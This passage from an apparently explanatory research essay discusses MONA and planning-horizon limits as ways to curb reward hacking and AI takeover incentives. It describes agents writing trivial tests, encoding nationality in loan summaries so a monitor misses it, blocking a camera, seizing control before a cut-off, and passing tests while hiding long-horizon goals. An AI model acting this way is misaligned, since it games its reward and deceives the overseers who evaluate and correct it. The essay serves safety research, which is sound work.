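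Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing would reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

### Training an agent without later rewards

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to train useful agents with a short horizon. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that follow.

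Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s,a) + A(s,a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Actual later rewards don't enter the formula, so the horizon is one step. The approval must not depend on what happens after the action.

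Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A fixed model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, all ten tests used the same already sorted list, and the code returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

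In the second environment, a language model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The applicant's nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. An agent that ignores nationality can earn at most 0.4 out of 1. MONA agents earned about that much, but ordinarily trained agents earned more because they had learned to write more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, which the monitor didn't detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, while the MONA agents' performance didn't change.

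The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid where an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents. After ordinary training, agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, they hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also corrected a policy that always hacked at the start of training.

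Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon from 1 to 50 steps in this grid, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When the approval was very noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizon still gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe too. A designer who doesn't know the easiest hack can't work out the longest safe horizon in advance.

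### What the short horizon costs

MONA agents earn less measured reward almost by definition. In the programming task this was an advantage, because the measured reward was misleading. When the measured reward is right, the agent misses good strategies whose value its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players until the game showed how strong it was, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

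The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of following an expert's policy from the next state onward, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, because it improves on the expert's choice at every step. But they advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and fix those systems' reward hacks.

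### What a short horizon doesn't prevent

The takeover example also shows a weakness of the argument for short horizons. The planner at 0.9 ignores the cut-off while it is far away, but still takes control eight steps before it if five steps of preparation are enough. A short horizon delays the incentive to take control and rules out slow plans, but not quick ones.

The agent can also cause harm it doesn't take into account, as when the planner at 0.9 accepted a reward despite a large penalty twenty steps later. A planner may predict six steps accurately and still choose an action that leads to a disaster on step seven. Wang and colleagues list shorter rollouts as one way to limit the effects of model errors, but they point out that a useful short rollout doesn't imply that a long-horizon safety condition holds. So a designer who shortens the horizon to prevent long-term scheming still needs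 other protection against delayed harm.

In MONA, an overseer who foresees harm from an action can disapprove of it, so the protection depends on the overseer. It also doesn't cover hacks that fit into a single step. For example, an agent in a programming task could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Designers also choose what counts as one step. If an agent can do a day's work before its next reward or response from the environment, a one-step horizon leaves a lot of room for such hacks.

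Shortening the horizon does not predictably make an agent safer or less capable. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They also acknowledge that a short-horizon agent could set up a longer hack by accident if the first part is rewarded soon, although they consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

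### How the long horizon comes back

A planner with short rollouts can still act on distant rewards if a terminal value estimates them. Approval plays the same role in MONA's formula. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the best policy from the next state onward, the one-step agent is optimal over the full horizon. This helps when the reward is right, but when it is wrong, the best policy under that reward is the hack, and the one-step agent learns it too. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers avoided this by calculating approval from a policy that pushes in only one box.

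The same thing can happen when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent again learned to express nationality through the tone of its summary, because the fixed model responded to that tone. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer's prediction of how the overseer would finish the task. At the other extreme, the overseer observes the whole real outcome and calculates the same credit as ordinary reinforcement learning, so MONA has no benefit.

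In practice, the overseer may be a learned model. Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that fails at the task has little chance to hack. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training could have improved the agent or brought the hacking back.

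Even a correct short-horizon training signal may not produce an agent with only short-term goals. In a comment exchange on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant worries that such training could accidentally produce long-term desires as well. Another agrees that this might happen but objects to treating it as inevitable, and cites the risk as a reason to use MONA. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a language model trained to predict one word at a time still writes coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training can produce behaviour organized over a longer time. MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning adds, but not tendencies the model already has.

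### Would a horizon limit last?

A designer may shorten the planning horizon because it produces better plans, and get some safety as a side effect. But the best guidance discount factor rises with the amount of data, so the performance reason for a short horizon weakens as the system improves. A designer who wants the limit for safety must then keep it even as it reduces performance more and more.

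The bound from Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues shows how the loss grows. For the earlier example with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, the table compares the horizon that minimizes the bound with an effective horizon fixed at 10 steps.

| Samples of each action in each state | Best horizon in the bound | Bound at the best horizon | Bound at a horizon of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
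| 10,900 | 10 | 95 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 85 | 92 |
| 1,090,000 | 100 | 50 | 90.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 5 | 90 |

Limiting the planning horizon does no harm at first, but with 100 million samples it raises the guaranteed maximum loss from 5 to 90. These figures are worst cases, and the actual increase in loss could stay small in problems where states have similar values.

The prediction that horizon limits will loosen is inferred from theorems and experiments on small problems. Evidence from larger systems is mixed. Amit and colleagues' simulated four-legged robot did best with a higher discount factor once it had more experience, and designers who use MBPO usually lengthen its rollouts as training progresses. Both fit the prediction. The *HaM-World* experiments varied the rollout length but kept the trained model fixed, so they don't show whether a better model would favour longer rollouts.

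Singh's experiments suggest that rollouts might not need to get longer, because a better score for the last state (the terminal value) let the same planner reach far more of the distant goals. A system like this can become much more far-sighted without longer rollouts, so a rule that limited only rollout length would miss the change. A direct test would train the same large system on increasing amounts of data and find the best horizon at each stage, with and without a terminal value.

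MONA's loss of reward would probably grow for a different reason. An agent that follows only approved plans gives up more reward when it could more often find good plans that its overseer can't foresee. Better overseers would reduce the loss.

### Limits in planning and limits in training

If an agent searches with a model when it acts, operators can set its planning horizon directly and change it without retraining, as *HaM-World* did. When MONA is used to train a neural network, the horizon determines which rewards are used in training, and the finished policy has no horizon setting to inspect. Changing the horizon takes further training. This limit isn't permanent either, because further training with ordinary reinforcement learning would bring back the incentive that MONA removed.

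A designer can check a planner's horizon by building pairs of situations that are identical for the length of the rollout and differ only afterwards. A planner with no terminal value should choose the same action in both. If it doesn't, information about later rewards is reaching it some other way.

A discount factor sets no sharp cut-off on how far ahead an agent plans, but a designer can estimate the factor from the agent's choices. In the earlier deal with the late penalty, the smallest reward the agent accepts is about 12 if its discount factor is 0.9 and about 82 if it is 0.99. The designer must also know what the agent's model predicts, because a planner at 0.99 also accepts a small reward if its model gives the penalty a low probability.

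When the limit is built into training, the designer needs a record of which rewards each update used and how the overseer produced its approval. Behavioural tests can supplement this record. In the loan environment, changing an applicant's nationality revealed the hack, but the researchers knew what to look for. A test for unknown hacks would have to compare the agent's measured reward with independent judgements of its work, as the separate programming tests did.

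A single test before release can't show that either limit will last. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence about executed behaviour from evidence about continued operation, which includes whether safety gets worse after updates and how reliable the system is across versions. Operators would therefore need to repeat the tests whenever the model, the terminal value, the approval or the horizon setting changes.

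Regulators could also limit the number of actions an agent takes without human involvement, which is easier to observe than its planning horizon. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by their autonomous action sequences. But limiting the number of actions doesn't limit the planning horizon. An agent with a one-step horizon can act a thousand times in a row, and an agent allowed only ten actions can choose them for a payoff a year later.

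For very capable agents, all the behavioural tests face a problem that Cohen and colleagues raise. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes it as the problem of how to find out whether a system would try to bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. A long-horizon agent that recognizes a test has a reason to choose as a short-horizon agent would, because passing lets it pursue its goals later. If it did, the paired situations would show no difference, and the designer would have to rely on the training records and on control over who can change the horizon.
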